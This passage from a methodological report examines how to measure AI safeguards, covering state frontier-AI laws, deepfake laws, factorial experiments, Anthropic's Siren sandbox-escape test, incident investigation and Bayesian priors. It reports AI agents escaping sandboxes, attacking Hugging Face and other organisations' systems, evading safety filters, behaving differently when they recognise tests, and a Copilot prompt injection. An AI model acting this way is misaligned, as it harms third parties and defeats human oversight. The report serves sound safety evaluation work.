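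Comparing companies instead of states does not help, because each law starts to apply to all large developers on the same day. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they also differ from large developers in many other ways.

The order of the start dates narrows down what each law could have added. Large developers have had to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so New York's framework rule changes little for them in 2027. The main additions on 1 January 2027 are the 72-hour reporting deadline and registration with New York and Illinois. Because both states' laws start that day, nobody can tell which of them caused a change. California's 15-day deadline matters little to a company that must report to either state within 72 hours.

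The most promising date is 1 January 2028. Illinois's framework rule and its audits start together then, but the companies will already have frameworks under the other two laws, so the audits are the main addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has a similar audit duty. If something changed abruptly in early 2028, the audits would be a better explanation than the frameworks. This would still be a before-and-after comparison, with no unaudited large developer to serve as a control for other changes.

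Comparisons based on start dates can also mislead because companies may act before the deadline. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. That gave companies nine months to prepare. Some may hire auditors for Illinois's law well before 2028, and Anthropic already has outside evaluators on its premises.

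### The reports as a source of data

The laws also create new incident records, but these will be of limited use for judging the laws. The states will publish yearly totals without company names, so researchers will not be able to compare companies or look at the months around a start date. One incident may also appear in all three states' totals, so adding them would count it three times. If the totals were close, that would mean only that the states had received the same reports.

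The incident totals may be close to zero anyway. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's definition require physical harm or a catastrophe. The fourth, deception by a model, counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in an attack involving about 700 agents. LawAI argue that incidents of this kind will often fall outside California's definition.

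OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about that attack. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The EU's definition is unclear about attacks that cause no physical damage, so whether a company reports one depends partly on how it reads the law. A comparison of reports in Europe and California would mostly reflect these differences in definition and interpretation.

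The definitions of reportable incidents may also change. A California executive order asks for amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI wants to include near misses. Such a change would probably make incident reporting more useful for safety, but it would also raise the number of reported incidents as soon as it took effect, so researchers would need to keep a separate count under the old definition.

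### The $500 million threshold

New York's revenue threshold seems to offer a substitute for the missing control group. All frontier developers must report critical incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish a framework and are subject to the law's penalties. A company with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, so comparing companies just above and just below the threshold could come close to a randomized experiment. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

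Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold requires many companies near it, and there are probably very few. Training a frontier model is so expensive that most developers either have revenue far above the threshold or belong to a group that does, and the law counts affiliates' revenue. A successful start-up may also grow so fast that it is near the threshold for only one year. From 2027, Illinois will publish a list of registered large developers, which will at least show how many there are.

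Suppose two companies were just above the line and two just below, and that incident rates typically differed between similar companies by a factor of about 1.6 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale). If the two pairs had the same average rate, the 95% interval for the effect would run from a 62% cut to a 166% rise, even if each company's rate were known exactly. Narrowing the interval would require more companies, or good records from before the companies crossed the line, rather than more conversations.

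The threshold also can't isolate the effect of New York's law, because California and Illinois use the same one. A company that crosses it comes under the heavier duties of all three states, including audits in Illinois from 2028. Because the laws apply the threshold to the previous calendar year, companies cross it on 1 January, when most of the new duties start. The design would therefore estimate the combined effect of these duties, even with hundreds of companies near the threshold.

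### Laws on sexual deepfakes

Comparisons between states work better for laws on what local people do than for laws on AI tools themselves. If Arizona makes it a crime to share a fake sexual image of someone, the threat of prosecution applies mainly to people in Arizona, and a teenager in another state has little reason to change what he does. By contrast, the EU prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. If a company responds by changing its image generator everywhere, Americans benefit too.

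State deepfake laws also started on many different dates, as the newer estimators require, but almost every state now has one, which leaves few states without one for comparison. The figures below come from Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) and *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 – Present*.

| Date | States with a sexual-deepfake law | States without one |
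|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 18 |
| 10 July 2025 | 45 | 5 |
| 9 January 2026 | 46 | 4 |

Thirteen of the 18 remaining states passed a law in about six months. A study of the laws' first weeks could use states that had not yet acted as a comparison group, but a study of their effects after a year would have only four or five such states. Those few could be unusual in ways that also affect deepfakes. Stone and colleagues faced a similar shortage when they studied rules that let pharmacies supply naloxone without an individual prescription, because 44 states had such rules by 2017. They tried four suitable methods, and the estimated effects on overdose deaths were all small and statistically insignificant, with some positive and others negative.

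The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025, while many states were passing their own laws, and it also covered the states that had none. Its criminal ban on publishing such images applied at once, and platforms had a year to set up a process for removing them. A date term can absorb the effect of a federal law only if that effect is the same in every state, and this one probably does more in states that had no law of their own.

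Suppose a state law alone cuts incidents by 20%, the federal law alone also cuts them by 20%, and the two together cut them by 25%. Before the federal law, comparing states with and without their own law would show the 20% effect. Afterwards, states with their own law would have 75 incidents for every 80 in the others, a difference of about 6%. That 6% is what a state law adds once the federal law is in force, and it is much smaller than the effect the early state laws had on their own.

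The count of 46 also combines laws that cover only images of children, only images of adults, or both. According to the mid-year report, 33 states had covered both by July 2025, but the later page gives 18 for January 2026. Coverage can hardly have shrunk that much in six months, so at least one figure is wrong or the two use different definitions. A study of laws protecting adults might have more than four states for comparison, but its author would have to read the laws to find out.

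Some states adopted several provisions at once. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists three Californian laws that took effect on 1 January 2025: one on sexual images of children, one on intimate images of adults, and one requiring social media platforms to let users report sexual deepfakes and to remove them. Arizona's extension of its intimate-image law to realistic fakes took effect on 25 September 2025 and places no such duty on platforms. Comparing enough states with and without the platform rule could show what it adds, unless platforms apply California's procedure nationwide.

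Researchers also need to know where each case happened. The anonymous posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted can't be assigned to states. Police, school or helpline records could be, but a new law may lead more victims to come forward.

### Nineteen days without two models

A measure that starts and then stops gives researchers two chances to see its effect. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). If misuse of AI had dropped on the first date and risen on the second, few explanations other than the withdrawal would fit both changes.

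The withdrawal could therefore help show whether the pause in the general release of new models, part of Anthropic's autumn package, prevented harm, since customers denied one model may use another for the same purpose. If harmful requests to older Claude models and to rival products had risen during the 19 days, Anthropic's own figures for the withdrawn models would overstate the benefit of withholding them.

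The test is weaker than it looks, partly because Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available only on 9 June. If this was one of the two models, as seems likely, it had three days of ordinary use before the withdrawal, too few for a baseline. Most of the evidence would have to come from the return on 1 July.

OpenAI, the obvious comparison company, was also affected. It had initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and LawAI dates the public release of one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 9 July. That leaves eight days after the models' return before another advanced model became widely available. To detect a 30% difference between those eight days and the 19 without the models, a researcher would need about 12 incidents a day when the models were available. The list of AI-assisted cyberattacks in the previous section has about one every two days.

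The episode also can't show whether any safeguard works. As with the Cruise suspension, harm from the withdrawn models would fall because nobody could use them. If Anthropic changed the models' filters before 1 July, their return would combine restored access with changed filters. Withdrawing models from customers also doesn't affect models that a company runs internally, such as the unreleased one that OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

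The best data would be Anthropic's own logs, which could show whether the customers who lost access sent the same requests to older Claude models. With thousands of flagged conversations a day, 19 days of logs might be enough. Outsiders would still see only part of the substitution, because the requests of customers who switched to a rival would be in the rival's logs.

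## Experiments and investigations inside AI companies

Besides having logs that outsiders lack, an AI company decides who gets which safeguard and when, so it can run experiments that outsiders cannot. It can switch a filter on for a random half of its customers, introduce several safeguards in random order, or retrain a model without one component of its safety training.

Random assignment removes most of the problems that affect studies of laws and incident records, because customers with and without the filter use the same model in the same week. A company that flags thousands of conversations a day could also collect the roughly 255 incidents needed to detect a 30% reduction within hours, while most public databases can't supply that many.

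In such an experiment, the company should assign whole accounts to each group, because a user whom the filter stops in one conversation can start another. It also has to count harm the same way in both groups. If the count comes from the filter under test, no harm will be recorded in the group without the filter. A separate monitor avoids this problem, though monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

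A company can randomise the introduction of new safeguards, as Norwegian researchers did with the reopening of gyms. Few people would defend the alternative of switching off an existing safeguard, such as a filter against bioweapons, for half of all users. Suppose a company has a new misuse filter and a new check on the actions of AI agents. In March it could randomly assign accounts to four groups, which get the filter, the check, both or neither. In May everyone gets both. The company can then compare all four combinations over March and April, and no account waits more than two months for either safeguard. However, it can't separate effects that take longer than that to appear.

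### Three safeguards, eight combinations

Three safeguards can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. An experiment that tests all eight is called a full factorial design. In an invented example, the safeguards are a warning notice, a misuse filter and a check on agents' actions. The warning has no effect. The filter and the check each prevent 40 incidents when used alone, but some of those incidents are the same, so together they prevent fewer than 80.

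| Safeguards in force | Incidents per million sessions | In the half design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No |
| Warning | 100 | Yes |
| Filter | 60 | Yes |
| Check | 60 | Yes |
| Warning and filter | 60 | No |
| Warning and check | 60 | No |
| Filter and check | 50 | No |
| All three | 50 | Yes |

To estimate the effect of the warning, the company compares the average of the four combinations that include it with the average of the four that don't. Both averages are 67.5, so the estimate is zero, which is correct. Every session helps estimate all three effects, so three separate experiments, each with its own control group, would need three times as many sessions for the same precision.

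A company could halve the number of combinations by running only the four marked in the table. The two with the warning average 75 incidents and the two without it average 60, so the warning appears to add 15 incidents even though it has no effect. Those 15 come from the overlap between the filter and the check. In this half design, the main effect of each safeguard is mixed with the interaction between the other two, and running more sessions doesn't separate them. In percentage terms, the warning still appears to raise incidents by 18%.

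The other four combinations give the opposite error, −15, and the average of the two halves is the correct zero. A company can therefore start with one half and run the other if the first result looks odd. When a safeguard is a software setting, running all eight combinations takes little more work than running four. Running only four helps more when each combination requires training another model.

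### Testing defences against sandbox escape

Anthropic has published an experiment that comes close to this design. An agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside.

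*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with more than 1,700 fixed scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox. Anthropic ran six Claude models through it without the safeguards in its released products. Because the scenarios are fixed, the researchers could change one thing, rerun the test and attribute any difference in the results to that change.

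| Change | How often models reached outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Rules about the sandbox's limits in the instructions | 68% to 96% less often |
| A tool for reporting holes in the sandbox | 7 to 33 percentage points less often |
| Both of these, plus auto mode | In 0% to 3.7% of scenarios |
| No deadlines or warnings about the cost of failure | At most 6 points' difference |
| No text granting broad authority or asking for a thorough search | 23 to 26 points less often in five of the six models |

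Auto mode is a check on agents' actions before they run, which O’Rahilly and Kaviani also tested and tuned separately.

The reporting tool looks valuable on its own, but it may add very little once the rules are in place. Without any of the defences, the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the rules alone cut this to about 2% or less. For those models, adding the tool and auto mode to the rules can therefore lower the rate by at most about two more percentage points, although the tool alone lowered it by at least seven.

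The results cover no defence, each defence alone and all three together, which are five of the eight possible combinations. Dividing the last two points between the tool and auto mode would also require results for pairs of defences. The estimates are also less precise than they would be with 1,700 independent scenarios, because scenarios that share a sandbox probably produce similar results.

### Why successive models are not an experiment

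The improvement between versions of Claude is larger than the effect of most single defences. Faisal reports that in a separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Comparing the two versions can't show which of Anthropic's measures contributed to this 92% drop.

Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models do better on the Siren test. Its researchers suspect that examples and exercises about respecting boundaries during training played a part, according to 杨, but too much else changed to isolate the effect of that training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and output up to 30% faster than version 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.3% and 5.1% on the separate test, which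 suggests that the cause is something the newest models share rather than something peculiar to Mythos 5.2, though they could share many things.

*Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the share of Siren scenarios in which models clearly misused what they found. It was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. The Mythos 5.1 result splits the improvement into two steps, but each step combines many changes, so the figures still don't separate their effects.

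Not all the changes helped, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it misused outside material half as often as its predecessor.

The newer model may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity during a broader audit of their behaviour, and awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures and objects that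 Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A rough calculation can assume that Mythos 5.2 never used outside material when it recognised a test, and otherwise used it in 39% of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did. It would then have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests for its overall rate to be 3.1%. If it recognised 43%, the overall rate would be 22%, so awareness would explain about half of the drop. But a sandbox with a password lying just outside may look more like a test than an audit conversation does, so the true share recognised could be well above 43%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

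Data from real use have a similar weakness. Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Fewer harmful requests, fewer false alarms or a laxer filter could each explain the drop. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks can't confirm that.

Fable and Mythos look like a better comparison, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. Giving both the same test requests would isolate the effect of the extra safeguards. Comparing incidents among their customers would mix that effect with differences between the customers, because Anthropic chose the Mythos customers partly for being trustworthy.

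To find out which part of training mattered, a company has to change one part and train again. Anthropic did this while investigating biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. Adding more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning stage (training by trial and reward) reduced biased reasoning on a test the researchers had kept out of training. Anthropic concludes only that the added exercises may account for some of the improvement in its newest models.

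Two training runs can produce somewhat different models by chance, even with identical settings. Running a thousand test scenarios on each model measures both models precisely, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between them is due to chance. Estimating that requires several training runs with the component and several without it.

### Whether test results can stand in for incidents

Serious incidents are rare, but tests produce thousands of results in a few days, so companies may use test results in place of incident data. This works if safeguards that improve test results also reduce incidents in roughly the same proportion.

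Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren scenarios. In Anthropic's own everyday use of the same model, monitoring found it working around safety filters or permission checks, or launching other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The two figures count different behaviour, and Siren's scenarios are meant to be tempting, so a Siren score doesn't measure the risk of an incident.

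A percentage reduction may carry over better from tests to real use, but only if the tests include the situations that cause real incidents. Suppose rules about the sandbox cut violations by 90% in tests where the agent can tell where the boundary is. If half of real incidents involve holes in the sandbox that nobody has noticed, and the rules don't prevent any of those, the rules would cut real incidents by 45%.

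Anthropic's tests have missed one such situation. The company investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Tests before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. They had never included a hacking exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted area.

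Anthropic then built a simulated version of the worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Mythos 5 also behaved worst in the real incidents, which is some evidence that the simulation measures the right thing. But the researchers designed the simulation around what Mythos 5 had done, so that model was likely to score badly anyway. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

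More realistic tests carry their own risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

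A company could check whether its tests predict how well safeguards work in real use. If it introduced five safeguards over a year, each for a random half of accounts, it could compare each safeguard's effect on test scores with its effect on the rate of harmful conversations. Five comparisons would be a small sample, but they could show whether the test at least ranks the safeguards correctly. The company would need to keep repeating the check, because training models to do well on a test may improve their scores more than their behaviour.

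### Explaining a single incident

Investigators can also study a single incident closely to try to identify what caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information they need.

| Information | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions | What the agent responded to, and at which step it went wrong |
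| System records and access | Exact version, records of changes, settings, access to the model | Whether a recent change introduced the problem, and whether it happens again |
| Tool information | Permissions, software versions, errors | Whether the agent had too much access or a faulty tool |

Public reports rarely contain much of the evidence available inside AI companies. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public record can't show whether Copilot failed to detect that the instructions were malicious, or detected this and followed them anyway. Better detection would help in the first case and better training in the second. Hoffmann (2025) writes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that outsiders often can't even tell which model a harmful system used.

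The logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept prompts and responses for 30 days by default, or up to two years after a violation of its rules. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach a public database. If AI incidents took about as long to be reported, investigators would find no logs unless the company had noticed the problem itself.

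Records of changes sometimes show what caused a behaviour. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a single change in Grok's standing instructions, which matched the behaviour because it told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

OpenAI had a harder case a month earlier, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Several changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that they might have caused the problem in combination. Undoing one change at a time can mislead investigators. If the flattery appears only when two changes are both present, removing either one stops it, so whichever they remove first looks like the sole cause. They would need to test all four combinations of the two changes being present or absent, as in a factorial experiment.

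Anthropic ran small experiments on its own incidents. The researchers restarted a model from a point in the record of an incident, changed one piece of evidence and observed what the model did next. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when they added clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5 continued even when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling the model which targets were permitted might therefore have prevented the Opus incident, but mild hints that the environment was real would probably not have prevented the Mythos incident.

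Repeated runs also show how much of an outcome was due to chance. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognizing in its reasoning that the internet was real. In most reruns it continued, so an investigator with only the original record could have overestimated how restrained the model usually was.

Even detailed records can be interpreted in different ways. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. After the reruns and an analysis of the models' internal activity, the company also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

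Incident investigations start from cases in which safeguards failed or were absent. They can show which safeguard would have helped, but not how many incidents the existing safeguards prevent. To estimate that number, investigators need records of the attempts that safeguards stopped.

### Two filters that each catch 90%

Records of stopped attempts are easy to misread when safeguards overlap. Suppose a company receives 1,000 harmful requests and has two filters, each of which would catch 90% of them alone. If their misses are unrelated, the second filter catches 90 of the 100 requests that the first lets through, and 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, the second catches nothing new and 10% get through. In general, the share that gets past both is

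0.01 + 0.09·ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses.

| Correlation of misses | Gets past both filters | Requests only the second filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

A company that designs the second filter to catch the first one's failures could get the combined failure rate below 1%, because the two filters' failures would then be negatively correlated.

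At a correlation of 0.3, the two filters together stop 963 requests. If they run in sequence, the company's log will show that the first stopped 900 and the second stopped 63, although the filters are equally good. Swapping their order would reverse these counts. Removing either filter would let 63 more requests through.

The company can measure how much its two filters overlap, without exposing anyone to more risk, by running both on every request, blocking whatever either one flags, and recording both results. Independent checks of a sample of the requests that passed would let it estimate what both filters missed.

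Anthropic did something similar on a tiny scale when it replayed the three incidents it had studied in depth through its monitoring systems. The cyber filters from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters behind auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one. These counts don't determine how many incidents the auto mode filters and the new monitors would catch together. The total would be two if the filters also missed the Mythos 5 incident, and three otherwise.

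The reasoning monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A second monitor that relied on the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. A monitor that looked only at the model's actions would be less likely to, and would probably catch more of the cases the first monitor missed, even if it caught fewer cases overall.

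Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Either isolation or the cyber filters alone would thus have prevented all three, so the effects of the two measures can't be added together.

### What embedded assessors could publish

Outsiders will rarely see the data behind such estimates, but assessors working inside a company can. For its investigation of the hacking incidents, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, long enough to study a few incidents but short for tracking safeguards as a company introduces them.

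A dated list of safeguard changes, with the share of users each one covered, would be the most useful thing for assessors to publish regularly. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of organisational changes, such as those to oversight and approval procedures. With the list, outside researchers could at least see which measures started together and which measures' effects they might be able to separate using public incident data.

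When two filters overlap, assessors could publish how many harmful requests each caught alone, how many both caught, and an estimate of how many both missed. They could also report test results for the same model with and without a given safeguard. According to Anthropic's system card, external evaluators already test a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both, so some of these comparisons may need little extra work.

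Experiments on real users need more care, because a company could publish only the flattering ones. Assessors could prevent this by recording the plan before an experiment starts, including which harms will count, and by reporting the result whatever it is. The company wouldn't have to reveal how many harmful requests it receives. A statement that a filter cut successful misuse by 30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 42%, reveals little about the company's customers and would be better evidence on that filter than any public incident database.

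## Prior assumptions and decisions when the data cannot separate effects

Without an experiment that varies the measures separately, analysts may have only records of measures that started together. An ordinary regression can't divide the combined effect of two such measures, but a Bayesian model always produces an estimate for each. It updates the analyst's prior with the data to give a posterior, the range of effects that remain plausible. If the data don't show how to divide the combined effect, the division comes from the prior.

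### How a prior divides a total

Suppose a company always introduces a check on agents' actions (A) together with a misuse filter (B). The data put their combined effect at −0.5 on the log scale, a cut in incidents of 39%, with a standard error of 0.1. The analyst gives each effect a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σA for the check and σB for the filter. With s as the standard error of the total, the estimate for A is

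estimate for A = total × σA² / (σA² + σB² + s²)

The formula for B's estimate is the same, but with σB² in the numerator. The table shows the results for three pairs of priors, with the standard deviation of each estimate after the ± sign.

| σA | σB | Effect of A | Effect of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.36 | −0.25 ± 0.36 | −0.49 ± 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.46 ± 0.14 | −0.02 ± 0.10 | −0.48 ± 0.10 |
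| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.02 ± 0.10 | −0.46 ± 0.14 | −0.48 ± 0.10 |

With equal priors, the estimate divides the combined effect equally between the two measures. The 95% interval for the combined effect runs from a 26% cut to a 50% cut, but the interval for A alone runs from a 61% cut to a 58% rise. The two estimates have a correlation of −0.96, so if one is too high, the other is almost certainly too low. More data of the same kind would hardly help, because even knowing the combined effect exactly would reduce the standard deviation of A's effect, on the log scale, only from 0.357 to 0.354.

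With unequal priors, the credit divides in proportion to their variances, here 25 to 1, a ratio the analyst could have worked out before collecting any data. The check appears to cut incidents by 37%, with an interval from 18% to 52%, while the filter appears to do almost nothing. Swapping the priors swaps these estimates, though a reader could easily take them for a firm finding about the check. The recorded incidents are equally probable under either pair of priors, so no test of fit can distinguish between them.

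A prior can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. If the analyst starts from the equal priors but assumes that neither measure can raise incidents, the uncertainty about each falls from 0.36 to about 0.15, entirely because of that assumption. The assumption would be risky here because a check on agents' actions may raise the number of recorded incidents by catching misbehaviour that nobody noticed before.

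### The priors in the pandemic models

The Imperial team's prior is a good example of how hard it is to be neutral. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, the *Nature* paper with the 81% estimate for lockdown, call their prior balanced. In the technical description from April, Flaxman and colleagues give its exact form for the effect α of each measure:

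α ~ Gamma(1/6, 1) − log(1.05)/6

This distribution puts most of its weight close to zero and has a long tail of large benefits. It gives a measure about a 48% chance of not reducing transmission, but the formula limits any harm to a 0.8% rise in the reproduction number and sets no limit on the benefit. The modellers chose the parameters so that the reproduction number with all the measures in force was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 105% of its starting level, so the prior assumes little about the size of the combined effect.

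The prior constrains how the total divides much more than it constrains the total itself. In a blog post, Lewis (2020), who had criticised similar methods in climate science, compared two ways of dividing the same overall reduction among the model's six effects (one for each of the five measures, plus an extra effect for whichever came first in a country). The prior density is 28,000 times as high when one effect accounts for nearly all of the reduction as when all six are equal. This figure is correct but exaggerates the bias, because the density is that high only in a tiny region. A fairer comparison, using the same formula, is the chance before any data that a single effect accounts for more than half of the total. That chance is about 82% under the prior, and would be 19% if every division were equally likely.

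The prior treats lockdown like any other measure, so it can't explain why lockdown had the largest estimated effect. It only makes it likely that one measure will account for most of the effect, and the timing of deaths determined which one. When Lewis reran the published code with a nearly flat prior, the other measures' effects rose markedly from almost zero, but lockdown remained dominant. Adding three days to the assumed delay between infection and death, and correcting one start date each for Spain and Sweden, made a bigger difference. School closure then had a slightly larger estimated effect than lockdown, even with the original prior. These reruns are one critic's work, but they suggest that the prior was not the assumption to which the results were most sensitive.

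Flaxman and colleagues also tested the measures one at a time with uninformative priors and found that each reduced transmission. This doesn't test how the total reduction was divided among the measures, because the estimate for a measure tested alone also includes the effects of the measures left out.

Brauner and colleagues thought harmful effects were possible but unlikely, so they put 80% of their prior on helpful ones. According to the *Supplementary material for ‘How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions’*, which reproduces an earlier version of the model, helpful effects average 0.2 on the log scale (an 18% cut) and harmful ones 0.05 (a 5% rise). This prior treats every division of the credit among the measures as almost equally likely, so it doesn't favour giving most of the credit to one measure.

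This prior does, however, favour a large combined effect. The average effect under it is a 14% cut in the reproduction number, so eight measures with that effect would together cut the number by 70%, before any data on deaths are used. The final estimate was 77%. With data from 41 countries on the combined effect, the prior probably made little difference, but it could dominate the result of a small study of AI incidents. An analyst who expects each of ten safeguards to cut incidents by 10% has already assumed a combined cut of 65%.

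Brauner and colleagues varied the prior on the effects in only three of the 206 alternative conditions they tested. Sharma and colleagues tried two alternative priors, a bell curve centred on zero and one half of that curve, which rules out harmful effects. The broad ranking of measures held across more than 600 conditions. But only a small minority of conditions in each study changed the prior, so this stability is weak evidence that the results don't depend on it.

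The weak correlations that Brauner and colleagues found between their estimates are better evidence. If the data could not separate the effects of some measures, and the split between them came from the prior, their estimates would have strong negative correlations, as in the worked example.

### Firearm laws and a survey of experts

American states have passed many firearm laws in overlapping combinations, and researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have used informative priors to study them. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) examines three kinds of law: rules on storing guns away from children, the right to carry a concealed gun, and "stand-your-ground" laws, which protect people who use lethal force in self-defence. RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm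 Deaths* (2020) reports that 18 states had the most permissive combination of the three. The researchers concluded that moving from that combination to the most restrictive one would probably reduce deaths, though they were uncertain about the estimates.

A later, larger study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), estimated the effects of ten policies on firearm deaths in all 50 states. The researchers used an earlier survey of gun policy experts only to set how large an effect was plausible. Their prior gave each policy a 95% chance of an effect between an 18% cut and a 22% rise in deaths. They made a rise and a fall equally likely, so the prior favored neither supporters nor opponents of gun control.

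The table shows the estimated change in firearm deaths five years after a law takes effect. Some rows combine two similar policies.

| Change in the law | Effect on deaths | 95% interval | Probability of fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | 2% rise | 6% cut to 11% rise | 31% |
| Minimum ages | 5% cut | 14% cut to 4% rise | 87% |
| Waiting periods | 5% cut | 12% cut to 4% rise | 86% |
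| Storage rules to protect children | 6% cut | 11% cut to no change | 98% |
| Easier concealed carry | 5% rise | 4% cut to 15% rise | 16% |
| Stand-your-ground | 3% rise | 2% cut to 9% rise | 14% |
| Most restrictive set instead of most permissive | 20% cut | 33% cut to 4% cut | 99% |

Most of the separate results are inconclusive, but the joint result is fairly clear because several small effects in the same direction add up to a large one. The joint interval is wider than any of the others, unlike in the worked example, where the sum was more precise than its parts. Schell and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly take imprecise results for single laws as evidence that the laws don't work.

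The 99% is a probability given the data, the model and the priors, as they point out. If states that tightened their laws were already changing in ways the model missed, the true probability could be much lower.

### Choosing priors for AI safeguards

Their study also followed most of the practices that make priors harder to abuse. The researchers registered the data, the model and the main comparisons in advance, explained where the prior came from, reported joint effects, and included results with uninformative priors. An analyst of AI safeguards should also print each prior next to its posterior. If the two intervals are nearly the same, the data have added little. The same table should include the correlation between each pair of estimates, because neither estimate should be interpreted alone when the correlation is near −1.

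Fixing the priors before seeing the outcomes prevents an analyst from trying several and keeping the one with the most convenient result. But it offers no protection when two measures always start together, because the analyst can predict how the priors will divide the effect between them. A company that finds its agent check expensive could register a narrow prior for it and a wide one for the filter, and the analysis would then attribute most of the effect to the filter. The remedy is to run the analysis with opposed priors, one from a believer in each measure. If a conclusion holds under both, the choice of prior matters little. In the worked example, the conclusion that the pair works holds under both priors, but no ranking of the two measures does.

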